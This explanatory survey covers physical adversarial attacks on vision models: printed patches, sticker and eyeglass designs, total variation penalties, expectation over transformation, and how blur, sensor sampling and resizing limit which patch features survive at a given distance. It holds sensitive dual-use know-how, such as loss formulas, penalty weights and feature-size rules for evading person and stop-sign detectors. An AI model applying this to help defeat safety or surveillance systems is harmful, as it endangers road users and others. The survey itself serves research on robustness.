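# Smooth, low-frequency and natural-looking perturbations in physical adversarial attacks

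## What a printed perturbation must survive

A physical adversarial attack makes a computer-vision model err by changing something in front of the camera. The change is usually a printed or painted pattern, such as a poster, a sticker on a road sign, or a design on a T-shirt or the frame of a pair of glasses. Researchers find the pattern by optimization, altering its colours step by step until a chosen model mislabels an object or fails to detect it. Since 2016 they have attacked face recognition, traffic-sign classifiers and person detectors this way, largely to learn how such systems fail. They often also require the pattern to be smooth, coarse or able to pass for an ordinary print, which affects both how well it works and who notices it.

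The idea began with digital images. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed that a neural network could mislabel a picture after a change too slight for people to see. Such a change is an adversarial perturbation: a change to an input, chosen by optimization, that makes a model err. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, write the digital problem as

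$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)$$

where x is the image, f(x) the model's answer, δ the perturbation and ‖δ‖ₚ a measure of its size. The attacker wants the smallest change that alters the answer. An adversarial patch gives up smallness. It stays within one region, where it may take any colours, so anyone can print it and place it in a scene. An unconstrained patch is one optimized without any requirement that it look natural. It tends to come out as a garish jumble, though its makers may still have penalized roughness.

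How well a perturbation works depends a good deal on what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's internals, so each optimization step can follow the gradient, which gives the effect of every pixel's colour on the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access and often optimizes against a different model, but the resulting pattern may work poorly on the target. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, optimized a patch against the detector YOLOv5 and had people hold a print of it at distances from 3.5 to 41 metres. The patch hid them from YOLOv5 74% of the time, and from six other detectors between 26% and 63% of the time. A patch optimized against two detectors at once hid them at least 75% of the time from each of the five detectors not used to optimize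 it.

Those percentages are attack success rates (ASR), the share of trials in which the attack has its intended effect. A detector draws a box around each object it finds and attaches a confidence score, and papers turn this output into a success rate in slightly different ways. Cheng and colleagues use 1 − TP/GT, where GT is the number of people in the pictures and TP is the number the detector finds. *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses 1 − TP′/TP, where TP′ is the number of detections under attack and TP is the number without an attack. Only the first formula counts people the detector would have missed anyway as successes for the patch. In the tests out to 41 metres, a random pattern used as a control scored between 4% and 19%, depending on the detector.

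Average precision (AP) scores a detector by combining, over all confidence thresholds, the share of its boxes that are right and the share of real objects that it finds. A lower AP under attack means a stronger attack, and AP and ASR usually agree. But Wei and colleagues found that an existing patch, T-SEA, lowered AP to 21.2%, compared with 37.7% for their own patch, yet hid fewer people (an ASR of 44.5% against 54.4%). T-SEA caused the detector to draw false boxes across the image while still finding the person, so a low AP alone doesn't show that a patch hides people. When Wei and colleagues photographed someone carrying a printed T-SEA patch, the ASR was 0% on five cameras and 5% on a sixth.

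### From the file to the model

A perturbation passes through a printer, air, a lens, a sensor and a lot of software between the attacker's file and the model. Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* that a physical perturbation must be much stronger than a digital one for a sensor to capture it.

Printing damages colour more than shape. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) printed eyeglass frames that made face-recognition models misidentify the wearer. When they altered whole faces digitally, an average change of 1.7 per pixel was enough to cause misidentification. Printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, too large for a perturbation that small to survive. The layout of a patch survives better. Cheng and colleagues printed a patch of 200 by 133 pixels on sheets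 of 72 by 50 centimetres, so each pixel was a square of nearly 4 millimetres, which any office printer can reproduce.

Sharif and colleagues added a non-printability score to keep the optimization away from colours a printer cannot make. For each pixel, the score multiplies together the distances from a set of printable colours, so it is zero when the pixel matches one of them. *TRAP* (2026), which attacks models that turn pictures and instructions into robot movements, instead uses a small neural network to imitate how printing and photographing shift colours.

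A printed perturbation must also survive distance. Haze mixes the object's colour with the sky's. At distance d, the object contributes a fraction e^(−βd) and the sky the rest, where β depends on the air. This fades bold shapes and fine texture in equal proportion, but the patch also shrinks in the image, which affects fine detail more. A sheet that spans 100 pixels at 4 metres spans 10 at 40 metres, where anything narrower than a tenth of the sheet is narrower than a pixel. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) photographed printed patches on seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book. Seen nearly head-on, the patches succeeded in 63% of views from less than a metre away, 61% from one to three metres and 25% from further away.

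The lens then spreads the light from each point over a small disc, and many cameras have an anti-aliasing filter that adds more blur. Stripes narrower than the disc fade towards their average colour, while broad stripes change only along their edges. Camera makers add the filter because a sensor that samples very fine stripes directly can record false broad ones, an effect called moiré that is familiar from photographs of woven cloth. If the blur is too weak, fine detail in a patch may likewise turn into an unintended coarse pattern.

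The sensor is a grid of square cells, each recording the average of the light falling on it. A checkerboard with many squares per cell therefore comes out plain grey, while a black block that covers many cells comes out black.

Before the camera outputs an image, its software fills in colours that individual cells did not measure, removes noise, corrects the white balance and often sharpens. Noise removal probably does the most damage to a fine perturbation, because faint speckle is hard to tell from sensor noise. Sharpening raises the contrast of the remaining edges but cannot restore detail that the sensor averaged away.

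It is not settled how much in-camera processing matters. Wei and colleagues photographed one well-known person-hiding patch with six cameras and got success rates of 35% on a Canon, 20% on three others, 10% on a Redmi phone and 0% on an iPhone. Each figure is based on about 20 pictures, so the best and worst cameras differ by only about seven pictures, and the cameras also have different lenses and sensors. Wei and colleagues conclude that in-camera processing inherently weakens patches, but in their own simulations the same patch's success rose from 19.7% to between 22.9% and 38.3% under four processing settings. Random noise also scored higher with simulated processing. Processing evidently changes the success rate, and whether the rate rises or falls depends on the settings.

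Last, software resizes the picture to the dimensions that the model expects. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats this step as part of the detector, written f = h ∘ g ∘ S, where S resizes and pads the image, g extracts features, and h outputs the boxes. The input in the six-camera study was 640 by 640 pixels. A photograph 3,840 pixels wide must shrink sixfold to fit, so each input pixel covers a six-by-six block of the original. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, observe that resizing in software and moving the camera away both mix neighbouring colours and flatten fine patterns, which weakens the adversarial signal.

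### Optimizing for many views at once

The standard answer to all this variation is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Instead of optimizing a pattern for a single image, EOT optimizes its average effect over randomly sampled views, sizes and lighting:

$$\arg\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y^{*} \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d(t(x'), t(x))\big]$$

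Here x is the original image or surface texture, x′ is the altered version, and t is a transformation drawn at random from a distribution T, such as a rotation combined with a change of brightness. P(y\* | t(x′)) is the probability the model assigns to y\*, the wrong answer the attacker wants. The term with d penalizes visible differences from the original, and the weight λ sets the strength of that penalty. At each step, the computer samples new transformations, averages the gradients and adjusts x′. A patch has no original to resemble, so patch methods usually drop the last term or replace it with a smoothness penalty.

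In simulation, Athalye and colleagues applied 1,000 random transformations to each of 1,000 altered images, and the classifier gave the intended wrong answer 96.4% of the time. They also 3D-printed a turtle, which the classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs, and a baseball, which it labelled an espresso in 59 of 100. The method guarantees nothing for conditions outside T, and because it optimizes an average over T, some conditions inside T can still make the pattern fail. *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2022) therefore replaces the average with a search for the worst transformation.

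What goes into T matters more than how wide it is. Cheng and colleagues took an older T-shirt patch method and made its random colour and noise changes three and ten times larger, and the average success rate fell from 22% to 10% and then 8%. Explicitly modelling haze, blur and sensor averaging raised their own method's success rate from 22% to 65%. In Yuan and Zhang's reconstructed scenes, however, patches optimized without EOT almost never worked beyond the original view. Geometric changes such as rotation, perspective and scale supplied most of the gain, while blur, noise and compression alone left success near zero. A smoothness penalty helped modestly and the non-printability score hardly at all. Distance probably explains the apparent conflict, because Yuan and Zhang concentrated on near and middle distances, where viewing angle reduces success most, whereas Cheng and colleagues tested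 out to 41 metres, where little more than coarse structure remains visible.

EOT can also produce coarse patterns without an explicit constraint. If a transformation t averages a block of patch pixels into one, fine differences within the block don't help the attack in that view. Every pixel in the block receives the same gradient from the view, so the optimization moves them together.

### Smooth, low-frequency, natural-looking

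Smooth, low-frequency and natural-looking are different properties, though papers often treat them as near-synonyms. A pattern is smooth if neighbouring pixels differ little, which researchers usually achieve by penalising total variation (TV), the sum of those differences. It is low-frequency if it has little fine detail, so that light and dark alternate only a few times across its width. It is natural-looking if people take it for something ordinary, which researchers have to establish from people's ratings or choices.

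A large black blob with a hard edge on white paper is nearly all low-frequency content, since the edge adds only a small share of high frequencies, and the blob survives blurring or shrinking. It is not smooth, because neighbouring pixels along the edge differ as much as pixels can. A grey sheet whose pixels alternate between two almost identical greys is smooth by that measure, but its only structure is the finest that the grid can hold, and a slight blur removes it. A photograph of grass looks natural but is neither smooth nor low-frequency, since every blade is a thin bright line beside a dark gap. Soft clouds of magenta and green are both smooth and low-frequency, but would still attract attention on a coat.

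Bagley and colleagues build patches from flat regions of colour with hard borders because such regions keep their structure when the image changes size. They want the patches to be coarse but don't need them to be smooth at the borders, and they contrast this design with the gradual colour transitions that a TV penalty encourages.

These restrictions are meant to help the pattern survive the camera and to keep people from noticing it. Sharif and colleagues gave both reasons for the smoothness penalty they applied to their glasses. They argued that natural images consist largely of patches in which colour changes gradually, so a smooth pattern helps the wearer plausibly deny an attack. They also noted that cameras are unlikely to capture extreme differences between adjacent pixels accurately.

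Looking natural and surviving the camera can conflict. A grass print may look natural but lose its adversarial effect in the camera if that effect depends on the blades, while the magenta clouds survive the camera but attract attention. The 2022 survey by Wei and colleagues describes a "trilemma" in which existing methods usually compromise among effectiveness, stealthiness and robustness. Part of the conflict comes from the optimization, because Athalye and colleagues found that a pattern generally needs a larger perturbation to withstand a wider range of transformations. The area a perturbation covers can also create a conflict. One of the three people who wore the printed glasses could not evade one of the models at all with normal-sized frames. Frames that covered 10% of the image worked in 80% of his pictures but were easier to notice.

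## Total variation penalties, from 2015 on

Before 2016 nobody knew whether a perturbation too slight for people to notice would still fool a classifier after being photographed. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) altered photographs so that the image classifier Inception v3 mislabelled them, changing no colour value by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. They printed the altered images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone from roughly straight ahead and ran the classifier on the results. They did not design the perturbations to withstand being photographed.

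Their measure, the destruction rate, is the share of successful perturbations that a transformation undoes:

$$d = \frac{N_{\text{recovered}}}{N_{\text{fooled}}}$$

Here N_fooled is the number of images that the classifier labels correctly before the alteration and incorrectly after it. N_recovered is the number of those that it labels correctly again after the transformation, which can be of any kind, such as blurring or printing and photographing.

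The rate depended heavily on the method used to make the perturbation. Photographing undid 12.5% of perturbations from a "fast" method, which computes the gradient once and moves every pixel up or down by the full allowance. It undid 40.4% from a basic iterative method, which takes many small steps, and 72.2% from a variant that steers the classifier towards the label it rated least likely. With an allowance of 2 instead of 16, the three rates were 61.1%, 71.7% and 82.1%.

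Kurakin and colleagues also applied simpler transformations to 1,000 images in software. No transformation undid all the perturbations. Blur, added noise and JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, undid up to 80% to 90% of those from the iterative methods. Changes in brightness and contrast undid less than 5% of those from the fast and basic iterative methods, and less than 20% of those from the least-likely-label variant.

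Kurakin and colleagues explain the ranking by arguing that the iterative methods make subtler adjustments, which a camera destroys more easily. An unexpected result supports this explanation. When they kept only images that the classifier got confidently wrong before printing, the destruction rate fell to 5.1% for the fast method but rose to 60.0% and 87.5% for the other two. Evidently, a confident mistake on the digital file can depend on detail that a photograph loses. But the fast method also changes every pixel by the maximum, which the iterative methods often don't, so the size of its changes may explain part of its advantage.

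Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that a moving car would defeat such perturbations, because each works only over a narrow range of distances. They perturbed 100 cropped photographs of stop signs to hide the signs from the detector YOLO, printed them on A4 paper and photographed each sheet from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. A real sign is much larger than a sheet of A4, so these distances correspond to a few metres on the road. The destruction rate, which is the share of perturbations that stopped working once printed and photographed, rose from 32% at 0.5 metres to 86% at 1.5 metres with an iterative method, and from 51% to 93% with the optimization method L-BFGS.

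They also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely made mistakes. In one case it mistook a perturbed sign for a sports ball in two frames but recognized it in the rest. They argued that a car could therefore protect itself by taking a majority vote over successive frames.

Lu and colleagues made another set of perturbations using a traffic-sign classifier instead of YOLO, and these came out coarser. In this set, however, the fast method's perturbations worked better from further away, with the destruction rate falling from 70% at 0.5 metres to 22% at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues attributed this to the coarseness. But the set contained only 30 signs, and YOLO detected nine of the unaltered ones at 1.5 metres, so the 22% is two signs out of nine. The other two methods in the set did no better at the longer distance.

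None of these perturbations was optimized over several distances. Lu and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether anyone could construct examples that stay adversarial under most viewing conditions, and EOT offered a way to do so the same year. Another remedy, penalizing fine detail directly, had already been published.

### From denoising to eyeglass frames

Total variation comes from image denoising. In 1992 Rudin, Osher and Fatemi proposed to clean a noisy image g by finding the image u that minimizes

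$$\mathrm{TV}(u) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i,j}(u_{i,j}-g_{i,j})^2$$

The second term keeps u close to g, and λ sets its weight against TV. Speckle creates a difference at almost every pixel, so removing it lowers TV a lot, while flattening a real outline lowers TV only a little and takes u far from g. Getreuer (2012) writes in *Rudin–Osher–Fatemi Total Variation Denoising using Split Bregman* that the TV term discourages oscillations but still allows discontinuities. An ordinary blur also removes noise, but it smears the outlines.

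Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, used the TV penalty to study how much of a picture a neural network retains. They searched for images that produced the same internal code as the original. A network discards much of a picture's low-level structure, so matching the code alone does not guarantee a natural-looking result, and they added TV as a rough substitute for a full model of natural images. They also remarked that perturbations like those of Szegedy and colleagues need structured high-frequency noise, which is very unlikely to occur in natural images. A penalty that favours natural images should therefore suppress the noise these perturbations need.

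Sharif and colleagues took up the penalty in 2016 for their printed eyeglass frames, hoping to make the frames both easier to explain away and easier for a camera to record. They minimized

$$\sum_{x \in X} L(x+r) + 0.15\,\mathrm{TV}(r) + 0.25\,\mathrm{NPS}(r)$$

where r is the colouring of the frames, X a set of photographs of the wearer and NPS the non-printability score. L is low when the model makes the intended mistake.

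Two of the three wearers evaded both face-recognition models in at least 97% of their pictures. Each wearer also tried to pass as one chosen person per model. Four of these six attempts succeeded in at least 87% of the pictures, and the other two in about 16%. The wearers stood in a room without exterior windows, at a fixed distance from the camera, so the experiment could not show whether smoothness helps at longer distances. Sharif and colleagues also did not print any frames optimized without the penalty. One optimization could take more than four hours on a laptop, and they tried few weights for the penalty.

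### How the penalty treats different patterns

Sharif and colleagues used the square-root form of TV:

$$\mathrm{TV}_{\text{root}}(r)=\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(r_{i+1,j}-r_{i,j})^2+(r_{i,j+1}-r_{i,j})^2}$$

The other common form adds the vertical and horizontal differences separately:

$$\mathrm{TV}_{\text{abs}}(r)=\sum_{i,j}|r_{i+1,j}-r_{i,j}|+|r_{i,j+1}-r_{i,j}|$$

Getreuer notes that rotating an image before it is divided into pixels changes the absolute-value form but not the square-root form. The absolute-value form penalizes a diagonal edge about 1.4 times as much as an upright edge of the same length. The square-root form has no well-defined gradient where the image is flat, so programmers often add a tiny constant under the root.

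Three patterns on a four-by-four pixel grid illustrate what TV penalizes. Each includes both full black (0) and full white (1). The checkerboard alternates 0 and 1 in both directions. In the ramp, every row is 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1. In the step, every row is 0, 0, 1, 1.

The grid has 12 pairs of horizontal neighbours and 12 pairs of vertical ones. In the checkerboard, all 24 pairs differ by 1, so the absolute-value TV is 24. In the ramp, each row has three differences of 1/3 and the columns have none, so the four rows give 4. In the step, each row has a single difference of 1, which also gives 4. In the square-root form, the nine checkerboard pixels with both a right-hand and a lower neighbour contribute √2 each, and the six with only one of the two contribute 1 each, for a total of 18.7.

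| Pattern | Absolute-value TV | Square-root TV | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 24 | 18.7 | 24 |
| Ramp | 4 | 4 | 1.3 |
| Step | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The ramp and the step have the same TV because the differences along a row that only rises always add up to the total rise, however gradual or sudden. TV therefore doesn't favour soft transitions over hard edges, although papers often describe it as encouraging gradual changes of colour. Squaring the differences does favour soft transitions, making the ramp's penalty a third of the step's. Mahendran and Vedaldi used the squared version to remove isolated spikes that ordinary TV had left in their reconstructions, and found that it washed out the image.

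The gap in TV between the checkerboard and the step widens as the grid grows. On a grid of n by n pixels, the absolute-value TV is 2n(n − 1) for the checkerboard and n for the step. At 100 by 100 pixels, these values are 19,800 and 100.

Real patterns fall between these extremes, and a sine wave shows how the penalty varies with spatial frequency. Take a row of N pixels whose brightness follows

$$r_n = A\sin(2\pi f n)$$

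where A is the amplitude and f the frequency in cycles per pixel. In each cycle the brightness climbs by 2A from trough to peak and falls by 2A back to the trough, so one cycle contributes 4A. The row holds fN cycles, and hence

$$\mathrm{TV} \approx 4AfN$$

The result is approximate because the pixels may not fall exactly on the wave's peaks. On a row of 200 pixels, a wave that ranges from black to white (A = 0.5) has a total variation of 2 if it completes one cycle and about 100 if it completes 50. A single hard edge between black and white has a total variation of 1 on a row of 200 or 2,000 pixels.

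TV thus grows in proportion to both frequency and amplitude. Fifty cycles at a fiftieth of the contrast have the same TV as one cycle at full contrast, so the penalty alone doesn't exclude faint fine texture. In practice, though, its gradient usually removes such texture. Slightly brightening a pixel on a slope increases the difference on one side and reduces it by the same amount on the other, so TV stays the same. At a peak, brightening the pixel increases both differences. The penalty therefore pushes every peak down and every trough up, and in the absolute-value form it pushes a faint ripple as hard as a bold stripe. A ripple survives only if it improves the attack objective by more than it adds to the penalty.

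The same reasoning gives a rough minimum size for the features of a patch. Suppose the patch is flat, and brightening any pixel within a square of s by s pixels lowers the attack loss by g per unit of brightness. Brightening the whole square by one unit gains gs². With a weight of λ, it adds 4sλ to the penalty, because the square has a perimeter of 4s. The change is worthwhile only if

$$s > \frac{4\lambda}{g}$$

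A larger weight therefore leads to larger blobs. But the threshold is in patch pixels, while the finest detail a camera can record depends on the size of the print, the lens and the distance. A weight that suits a poster at five metres may be too small at 30 metres, where the penalty would still allow blobs that the camera averages away.

### Stop signs and people

In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) tried to hide stop signs from object detectors, which Lu and colleagues had failed to do. They started from an algorithm for fooling sign classifiers that limited the perturbation by penalizing its Lp norm, a measure of the overall size of its pixel values. In their first experiments, this penalty produced heavily pixelated patterns that worked less well, especially from further away. They replaced the norm with the absolute-value form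 of TV and report that the smoother patterns worked over a longer range.

An Lp norm can't make a pattern smooth, because it doesn't depend on where the pixels are. The checkerboard and the step in the example above each contain eight black and eight white pixels, so every Lp norm is the same for both.

Eykholt and colleagues filmed their signs from 30 feet (about 9 metres) away until the sign left the camera's view. A poster covering the whole sign hid it from YOLO v2 in 85.6% of frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors. Two stickers on a real sign hid it in 85.0% of frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. They then ran another detector, Faster R-CNN, on videos of the same designs. It missed the sign with the poster in 85.9% of frames indoors but only 40.2% outdoors, and the sign with the stickers in 58.9% indoors and 18.9% outdoors.

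These results are far better than those of Lu and colleagues, and a car that took a majority vote over the frames would often have missed the sign. TV accounts for only part of the improvement, because Eykholt and colleagues also wrote a new attack loss for detectors and placed the sign at random positions and angles during the optimization. They give no figures comparing the norm with TV. They observed that the attack failed in poor light, at long distances and at sharp angles, when the camera recorded little more than the sign's shape, colour and lettering.

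Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, carried the penalty over to person detection. People are a harder target than stop signs, because they differ in clothing, build and pose, and offer no fixed spot for a patch. Thys and colleagues made a patch about 40 centimetres square, later known as AdvPatch, for a person to hold in front of the body. They minimized

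$$L = \alpha L_{\text{nps}} + \beta L_{\text{tv}} + L_{\text{obj}}$$

where L_nps is a non-printability score and L_tv is the square-root TV. L_obj is the highest "objectness" score in the image, YOLOv2's estimate that a box contains an object of any kind. The random transformations in their optimization included rotation, scaling, noise, brightness and contrast. They did not include blur, so only the scaling and the TV term worked directly against detail too fine for a camera.

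They pasted the patches digitally into test photographs and used a detection threshold of 0.4. With a patch of random noise, YOLOv2 still found 87.1% of the people it had found without a patch. With the best optimized patch, it found 26.5%. With a patch optimized to lower the "person" class score instead of the objectness score, it found 77.6%, so the choice of attack loss mattered a great deal. Every optimized version included the TV term, so these figures don't isolate its effect. For the printed patch, Thys and colleagues provide video footage and judge that it works quite well, but they give no frame counts.

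They set α and β empirically and released their code, but their paper gives no values. Published weights are hard to compare because some programs add up the differences over the whole patch and others average them, which changes the scale by a factor of 90,000 for a patch of 300 by 300 pixels. The effect of a weight also depends on resolution. If a patch keeps its printed size but has twice as many pixels along each side, each pixel covers a quarter of the area and has about a quarter of the effect on the model. By the rule s > 4λ/g, the smallest worthwhile square is then four times as many pixels wide, or twice as wide in print. The 0.15 that Sharif and colleagues used for their frames is therefore little guide to the right weight for a T-shirt.

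### Testing the penalty on its own

The total variation penalty remains standard. Bagley and colleagues (2025) compared their flat-colour patches with and without it, and Yuan and Zhang (2026) tested a smoothness penalty among other components. The total variation penalty takes little computation and a few lines of code, and it works with any attack loss.

A less common way to get smooth patterns is to generate the patch with a small convolutional network and optimize the network's weights instead of the pixels. Such a network typically enlarges a coarse grid of numbers in stages, and at each stage it computes neighbouring pixels from overlapping inputs with the same weights. Neighbouring pixels therefore tend to be similar without any penalty, and the attacker has no TV weight to tune. The degree of smoothness depends on the network's design and on how long the optimization runs, so it is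 harder to state in a single number.

Few papers compare photographed attacks made with and without a TV penalty under otherwise identical conditions. The three papers that did most to establish the penalty for printed attacks (on glasses, stop signs and person detection) include no measurement of its effect in front of a camera.

In *Powerful Physical Adversarial Examples Against Practical Face Recognition Systems*, Singh, Araki and Kakizaki (2022) studied printed photographs like those people submit for identity documents. Each showed a face wearing adversarial glasses, designed to make the system match the photograph to someone else. They compared attacks with no smoothness penalty, with ordinary TV, and with a modified TV that applies only where two neighbouring pixels have both changed from their starting values by more than a threshold. They ran each version with four optimization algorithms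 and in several settings, making 100 digital examples and up to 10 prints for each combination.

In the digital white-box tests, ordinary TV lowered the success rate, while the modified version did about as well as no penalty. Some loss is expected, since any penalty rules out patterns that the attack could otherwise use. Singh and colleagues argue that ordinary TV restricts the search from the first step and prevents small regions of strongly different colour. The second point fits the size threshold above, because a small region has a long perimeter for its area. In photographs of the prints, the modified penalty had 1.17 times the mean success rate of ordinary TV in white-box tests and 1.97 times in black-box tests, where the attacker could not inspect the model.

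However, their experiment was a mild test of smoothness because it largely excluded distance and blur, the conditions in which a smooth pattern should have its greatest advantage. They moved the camera along an arc about 15 centimetres from the print and discarded blurry photographs before running the face-recognition model. They also printed only examples that had already succeeded digitally.

Yuan and Zhang's scenes varied in distance, and they may have found only a modest benefit because they used EOT, which can leave less fine detail for the penalty to remove. The penalty probably matters more when the sampled views are all close and sharp, or when the attacker optimizes on photographs taken from a single distance, as with the 2016 glasses.

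## Why coarse patterns survive blur and resampling

Kurakin and colleagues found that blur and JPEG compression undid many perturbations that survived changes in brightness and contrast. Eykholt and colleagues found that heavily pixelated patterns worked less well from a distance than smoother ones. The Fourier transform, which represents any image as a sum of waves of different spatial frequencies, accounts for both results. Blur weakens the fine waves far more than the coarse ones, whereas a change in contrast scales them all equally.

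### How blur weakens each frequency

Blurring replaces each point of an image with a weighted average of the points around it. Blurring a single wave therefore averages shifted copies of it, which partly cancel and leave a weaker wave of the same frequency. Fine waves cancel more, since the same shift is a larger part of their cycle. Stanford CS248A's *Sampling and Anti-aliasing* (2026), a computer graphics lecture, gives the general rule that averaging across an image multiplies each frequency by its own factor, and a wider average keeps only lower frequencies. Engineers call this set of factors the modulation transfer function (MTF).

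For a Gaussian blur, whose weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ pixels, the factor at f cycles per pixel is

$$H_{\text{blur}}(f) = \exp(-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2)$$

Doubling the frequency therefore costs a wave as much as doubling the blur.

A sensor cell of width w gives every point on its surface the same weight, so its factor is the average of a wave over that width:

$$H_{\text{cell}}(f) = \frac{1}{w}\int_{-w/2}^{w/2}\cos(2\pi f x)\,dx = \frac{\sin(\pi w f)}{\pi w f}$$

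This function, called a sinc, first reaches zero at f = 1/w. SPIE's *Detector Footprint Modulation Transfer Function* explains that this happens because exactly one cycle fits on each cell, so every cell collects the same amount of light wherever the stripes fall.

| Frequency (cycles per pixel) | Left by Gaussian blur, σ = 1 pixel | Left by a sensor cell one pixel wide | Left by both |
|---|---|---|---|
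| 0.05 | 95% | over 99% | 95% |
| 0.10 | 82% | 98% | 81% |
| 0.25 | 29% | 90% | 26% |
| 0.50 | 0.7% | 64% | 0.5% |

The sensor cell reduces contrast less than blur does. Even at half a cycle per pixel, it removes only about 36% of the contrast, according to Opticks' *Static Contributors to the MTF*, a page of software documentation. A one-pixel blur removes almost all of the contrast at that frequency.

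When an image passes through several stages, their factors multiply. Two Gaussian blurs of one pixel each leave 91% of the amplitude at 0.05 cycles per pixel but only 8% at 0.25. So a coarse pattern can pass through a lens, a sensor and a resize with most of its contrast, while a fine one loses a large share at each stage. Multiplying the factors is strictly correct only for stages that treat every part of an image alike. Noise removal inside a camera often adapts to the picture, so no single set of factors describes it.

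### The Nyquist limit and false patterns

The finest wave that a row of pixels can record has one light pixel and one dark pixel per cycle, which is the Nyquist limit of half a cycle per pixel. Even at this limit, the result depends on how the stripes line up with the pixels. If each stripe falls exactly on one pixel, the pixels alternate between light and dark, but if each pixel is split evenly between two stripes, they all come out the same grey.

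The camera records a wave beyond the limit as a false, coarser pattern. This effect is called aliasing, and it causes moiré. For example, stripes at 0.9 cycles per pixel give exactly the same sample values as stripes at 0.1 cycles per pixel, so they appear with ten pixels to a cycle. Averaging over the sensor cell leaves the false stripes with 11% of the original contrast, and a lens blur of half a pixel reduces that to about 0.2%. An anti-aliasing filter has to supply this blur before the sensor samples the light, because software cannot distinguish the false stripes from real ones afterwards.

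An attacker could hardly rely on a false pattern, because it changes too quickly with distance. If the camera moves 5% farther away, stripes at 0.9 cycles per pixel rise to 0.945, and the false pattern's cycle lengthens from 10 pixels to 18. A real pattern with a 10-pixel cycle would shrink only to 9.5 pixels.

Software that shrinks an image samples it a second time, with the same risk. Nearest-neighbour resizing keeps one pixel from each block and discards the others. Ordinary bilinear resizing averages the four pixels closest to each sampling point, however large the block is. When it shrinks an image sixfold, it uses 4 of the 36 pixels in each block. When it shrinks an image threefold, the sampling point normally lands on the middle pixel, so only that pixel is used. Area resizing averages the whole block.

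*On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, 2021) compared the resizing functions in common software libraries. By default, those in PyTorch, TensorFlow and OpenCV averaged over a fixed width and produced results close to nearest-neighbour sampling. PIL widened the average in proportion to the reduction, as signal processing requires.

Shrinking an image threefold puts stripes that repeat every four pixels at 0.75 cycles per new pixel. This is above the limit of 0.5, so they reappear as false stripes that repeat every four new pixels. The contrast of the false stripes depends on the resizing method. Nearest-neighbour and fixed-width bilinear resizing keep the full original contrast, area resizing keeps 33%, and bilinear resizing with a properly widened filter keeps 11%. Stripes that repeat every 24 pixels keep at least 95% of their contrast under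 all four methods.

*Using Frequency Attention to Make Adversarial Patch Powerful Against Person Detector* (Lei, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes bilinear resizing as a low-pass filter and attributes the weakness of shrunken patches to this filtering. That description fits only the widened version. The fixed-width version preserves the contrast of fine detail but scrambles its layout, which harms an attack that depends on the layout just as much.

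### A half-metre patch at 4, 20 and 40 metres

Take a patch 50 centimetres wide and 133 coloured squares across, the same width and resolution as the one that Cheng and colleagues printed. Suppose the camera's image is 1,920 pixels wide and covers a horizontal angle of 65 degrees, and that software then shrinks the image to 640 pixels. Geometry gives the camera's focal length in pixels:

$$F = \frac{960}{\tan 32.5^\circ} \approx 1{,}507$$

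An object of width W at distance d spans FW/d pixels in the photograph and a third of that in the model's input. The patch therefore spans about 63 input pixels at 4 metres, 13 at 20 metres and 6 at 40 metres. Each cycle of a pattern needs at least two pixels, so the input can hold at most about 31, 6 and 3 cycles across the patch at these distances, whereas the print has room for 66. Each input pixel covers 8 millimetres of the print at 4 metres and 8 centimetres at 40 metres. A person 1.7 metres tall would span about 21 input pixels at 40 metres.

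These are upper limits, since they leave out the loss of contrast. Averaging over sensor cells and then over blocks of three pixels is equivalent to averaging over one cell three times as wide. With a lens blur of one photograph pixel, the combined factor is

$$H(f) = \exp(-2\pi^2 f^2)\,\frac{\sin(3\pi f)}{3\pi f}$$

where f is in cycles per photograph pixel.

| Cycles across the patch | Contrast left at 4 m | At 20 m | At 40 m |
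|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99% | 98% | 91% |
| 3 | 99% | 80% | 40% |
| 10 | 91% | 6%, as a false pattern | under 1% |
| 30 | 40% | under 1% | under 1% |

Ten cycles at 4 metres keep the same contrast as one cycle at 40 metres, because each cycle covers the same number of pixels. The size of the smallest useful feature therefore grows in proportion to distance. With a longer lens, or a model that processes the photograph at full resolution, the values in the table would apply at greater distances.

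### Large shapes with hard edges

A sharp edge contains waves of every frequency, but the fine ones are weak. Equal black and white bars are the sum of one wave that repeats as often as the bars do and finer waves at 3, 5, 7 and so on times its frequency, with 1/3, 1/5, 1/7 and so on of its amplitude. The first wave accounts for 81% of the variance in brightness and the second for 9%. The remaining waves mostly sharpen the corners. Blur that removes them leaves bars with soft edges in the same places.

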